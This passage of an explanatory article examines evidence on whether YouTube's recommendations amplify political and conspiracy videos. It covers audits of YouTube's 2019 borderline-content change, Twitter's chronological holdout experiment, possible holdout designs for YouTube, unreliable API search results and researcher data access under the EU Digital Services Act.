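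The 75% figure should not be applied to YouTube, because someone who wants a hat already knows to search for one, while a viewer can't search for a channel they have never heard of. Recommendations may therefore cause a larger share of clicks on obscure political channels, and a smaller share on channels whose subscribers would have watched anyway.

The method would also be harder to use on YouTube. The Amazon study covered a list that was not personalised, but YouTube's sidebar depends on the viewer's history. People who arrive in a surge may therefore see different suggestions from A's regular audience. Visits from YouTube's homepage can't count as direct, because the homepage consists largely of recommendations. News that draws many viewers to one political video often raises interest in others on the same subject. Researchers would have to discard those surges, and the remaining ones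 might not be typical of political viewing.

If enough suitable surges remained, researchers could use them to study directional asymmetry. Surges to A's videos would show how many people recommendations send from A to B, and surges to B's videos would show how many they send from B to A. This would compare recommendations with unaided choice, but it would not show whether YouTube recommended B more often than co-viewing predicts.

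### YouTube's change to borderline recommendations

Changes to the recommender can also serve as natural experiments. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting miracle cures or false claims about 9/11. It said in June that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by more than 50%, and in December that it had fallen by 70%. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* notes that there is little public evidence for the 50% figure.

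*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) measured the change from outside YouTube. Chaslot is the former Google engineer whose 2016 test helped start the debate. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, a program with no watch history opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the top 20 recommendations. The researchers analysed each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which accounted for more than eight million recommendations in total.

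They trained a classifier to estimate whether a video promoted a conspiracy theory, using its title, description, transcript and comments. In tests, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

Conspiracy videos' share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% in late 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the view count of the video it appeared beside, because more people see recommendations beside popular videos. By this measure, the share rebounded after May, and at the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

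This doesn't necessarily contradict YouTube's 70% figure. YouTube measured watch time, while Faddoul and colleagues measured how often recommendations appeared beside news and information videos. The two measures also covered different content. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for videos on the topics YouTube had named, such as miracle cures and 9/11, but many for videos about aliens, prophecies and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret plot within the US government.

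The clearest evidence that YouTube intervened comes from individual channels. The ten channels with the most conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 accounted for more than 20% of the total then and less than 0.5% afterwards. Channels chosen for their high counts would likely have declined somewhat anyway, but this drop is too large for that to be the main reason. Over the same period, five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% of conspiratorial recommendations to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that YouTube was treating such channels as trusted sources even when they mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones.

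### What a before-and-after comparison can't rule out

It is harder to say how much of the overall fall YouTube caused. The data begin less than four months before the announcement, and the peak came shortly before it, so the share might have fallen anyway. Interest in political conspiracies may have been unusually high around the US midterm elections in November 2018. Creators may have uploaded fewer conspiracy videos or changed their wording, and a classifier trained on known theories could miss new ones.

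A comparison group would help. Researchers could follow videos that YouTube did not target but that faced the same seasons and news, and then calculate

effect of the policy = (change for targeted videos) − (change for comparison videos)

Suppose the targeted videos' share of recommendations fell from 10% to 4%, while a comparison group's share fell from 10% to 8%. The policy's estimated effect would be a reduction of four percentage points, not six. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Faddoul and colleagues had no comparison group.

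Even a perfect estimate of the policy's effect would not show whether the earlier recommendations matched audience behaviour. Recommendations of conspiracy videos would fall if YouTube had been amplifying them and stopped, but also if it had been matching viewers' habits and then started recommending these videos less than co-viewing would predict.

The change also makes it difficult to compare audits from different years. Faddoul and colleagues used one method and largely the same channels throughout, and found that conspiracy videos were about three times as common in recommendations in late 2018 as in early June 2019. Two audits six months apart could therefore disagree even if both were correct. Readers can infer little about YouTube in 2016 or 2017 from the studies that found few rabbit holes from 2020 onwards, or about today's system from evidence gathered in those earlier years. But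 the 2019 change can't explain why the Haroon and Ibrahim audits found opposite political leanings, because both took place after it.

### Holdout experiments

In a holdout experiment, the platform randomly withholds a feature from some users and compares them with users who have it during the same period. News and seasons then affect both groups equally.

The best-known political example is the chronological control group mentioned earlier, a random 1% of Twitter users whose timelines had no personalised ranking. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. For a set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators, they calculated

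amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users who saw any of the tweets) ÷ (share of chronological users who did) − 1

An amplification of 0% means that the tweets reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means that ranking doubled their reach.

The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right more than the one on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no clear difference in Germany. Parties on the far left and far right were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

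Yet the researchers found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians. The two results can both hold because the audiences of a party's politicians can overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles each politician's reach from 10 users to 20. In both parties, the same 10 chronological users see both politicians. If the same 20 ranked-timeline users see both of the left party's politicians, the party's reach also doubles, from 10 to 20. If the right party's politicians each reach a different 20, their party's reach rises from 10 to 40. Ranking then amplifies the right party more than the left, even though it amplifies every politician equally.

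Huszár and colleagues warn that the control group was not completely isolated. Its members saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the two groups more alike and the measured effects too small. The experiment also doesn't show why the right gained more. The ranking system learned from users' activity, so it may have promoted right-wing parties' tweets because users engaged with them more, or some other part of its design may have favoured them.

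*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' engagement-based timelines on Twitter with their chronological ones. News outlets were much more prominent in the chronological timelines, perhaps because they post so often. Ranking therefore reduced their prominence relative to that baseline, though a different baseline could give another answer. A chronological list of videos from people's YouTube subscriptions would similarly favour channels that upload often. The most recent randomised test of one-sided video recommendations, the 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues, used a copy of YouTube rather than the site itself.

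### The data YouTube would need to release

A holdout on YouTube could hide only some recommendations. Whenever the system was about to recommend B beside one of A's videos, it could show the recommendation to a random half of viewers and hide it from the rest. Because the system would have selected both halves in the same way, they would have similar tastes on average. Researchers would need four kinds of data to use such an experiment.

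| Data | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| Impressions: each recommendation shown, with its place and position | How often YouTube offered B to A's viewers |
| Clicks on those recommendations | How often viewers accepted the offer |
| Source of each view: homepage, sidebar, autoplay, search, subscription or outside link | How many people reached B in other ways |
| Co-viewing of A and B among people randomly not shown the recommendation | How many of A's viewers would have watched B anyway |

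The data in the last row are essential for separating audience behaviour from amplification. In the earlier feedback-loop example, the viewing of people who were not shown the recommendation would reveal the 5% overlap that click logs could not recover.

Suppose that without recommendations between the two channels, 10% of A's viewers watch B within a week and 2% of B's viewers watch A. With recommendations, the figures are 12% and 2.4%. Recommendations have increased viewing by a fifth in both directions, but the imbalance is still five to one, so it comes from the audience. If the figures with recommendations were 20% and 2.4%, the imbalance would be more than eight to one, and the recommender would have added to it.

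Hiding B from the sidebar would not remove all the influence of recommendations. People may still see B on the homepage, so YouTube would have to hide it there too. Existing users may also have discovered B through a recommendation years ago. A long holdout among new users would reduce this problem, although friends could still send them videos that YouTube had recommended.

YouTube already runs live experiments, such as its test of the correction for position bias, so it is technically able to run a holdout. It may already have some of the relevant results.

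### Faults in YouTube's research interface

The main public source of YouTube data is the Data API, through which programs can request details of videos, channels and comments. It doesn't give researchers access to viewers' histories or the recommendations viewers were shown. It used to return a list of related videos, which researchers used as a rough guide to recommendations, until YouTube removed that feature in 2023.

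The API's search function is also unreliable, which affects the supply benchmark because researchers often use it to count the videos on a topic. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, ran 11 searches every week for six months. For popular topics such as the war in Ukraine, the API returned about 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for earlier days. Most, and possibly all, of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

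The team also searched for videos published in the month before the June 2024 European Parliament elections. The same search returned 8,354 videos on 10 June but only 610 in late October. Many results were irrelevant, but the number that matched the topic's keywords also fell, from 2,105 to 485. An auditor who estimated the supply of political videos a few months after an election could miss most of them. If the search function lost one side's videos faster than the other's, YouTube's recommendations could appear biased when they were not.

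In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) repeated identical API searches on six past events and topics every five days for 12 weeks. For some topics, only about 46% of the videos in the last set had also appeared in the first. The number of results was far below the API's limit, so the limit can't explain the changes. Efstratiou found that requests for specific videos were more reliable than searches. Researchers who already have a list of channels can therefore avoid part of the problem, but they still need a representative list.

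Limits on the number of requests have also hampered research. *SwitchTube* (2026), which describes an app for giving people more control over their YouTube use, reports that YouTube did not reply to a request for a higher limit, even after the researchers contacted managers they knew at Google. YouTube has offered higher limits to approved academics since July 2022. But Rieder and colleagues conclude that the search function is still inadequate for the research that EU law is meant to support.

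### Access under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, including YouTube, to give researchers access to data. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for YouTube because the platform is established in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes two routes to the data. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data. For other data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. These risks include harm to civic discourse and elections (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so a study of political recommendations could qualify.

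Researchers now have somewhat stronger grounds to collect public data. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, in its first decision against a platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under this decision, platforms can't use their terms of service to ban researchers from scraping public data, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. YouTube already permitted scraping through its researcher programme, according to Democracy Reporting International (2025). But researchers can't learn from scraped public pages what YouTube showed to real viewers or what those viewers watched.

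Those data would have to come through the regulators, who began accepting applications on 28 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data that day. In February 2026 the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed five of the seven criteria, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The European Commission reported in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for data from social media platforms, but did not say whether any concerned YouTube.

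Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. No one had therefore obtained YouTube's internal data by this route. Approval would not bring immediate access, because the regulator must then send the platform a formal request, which the platform can ask to change, and mediation may follow, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

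Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, which could include holdouts. But Bruns reports that the catalogues in which platforms must describe their data are still superficial, so applicants may have to request results without knowing whether the experiments were run. The regulators' route covers data that a platform already holds. If YouTube has never withheld political recommendations at random, a successful application could provide impressions, clicks and the sources of views, but not a record of what people watched without the recommendations.
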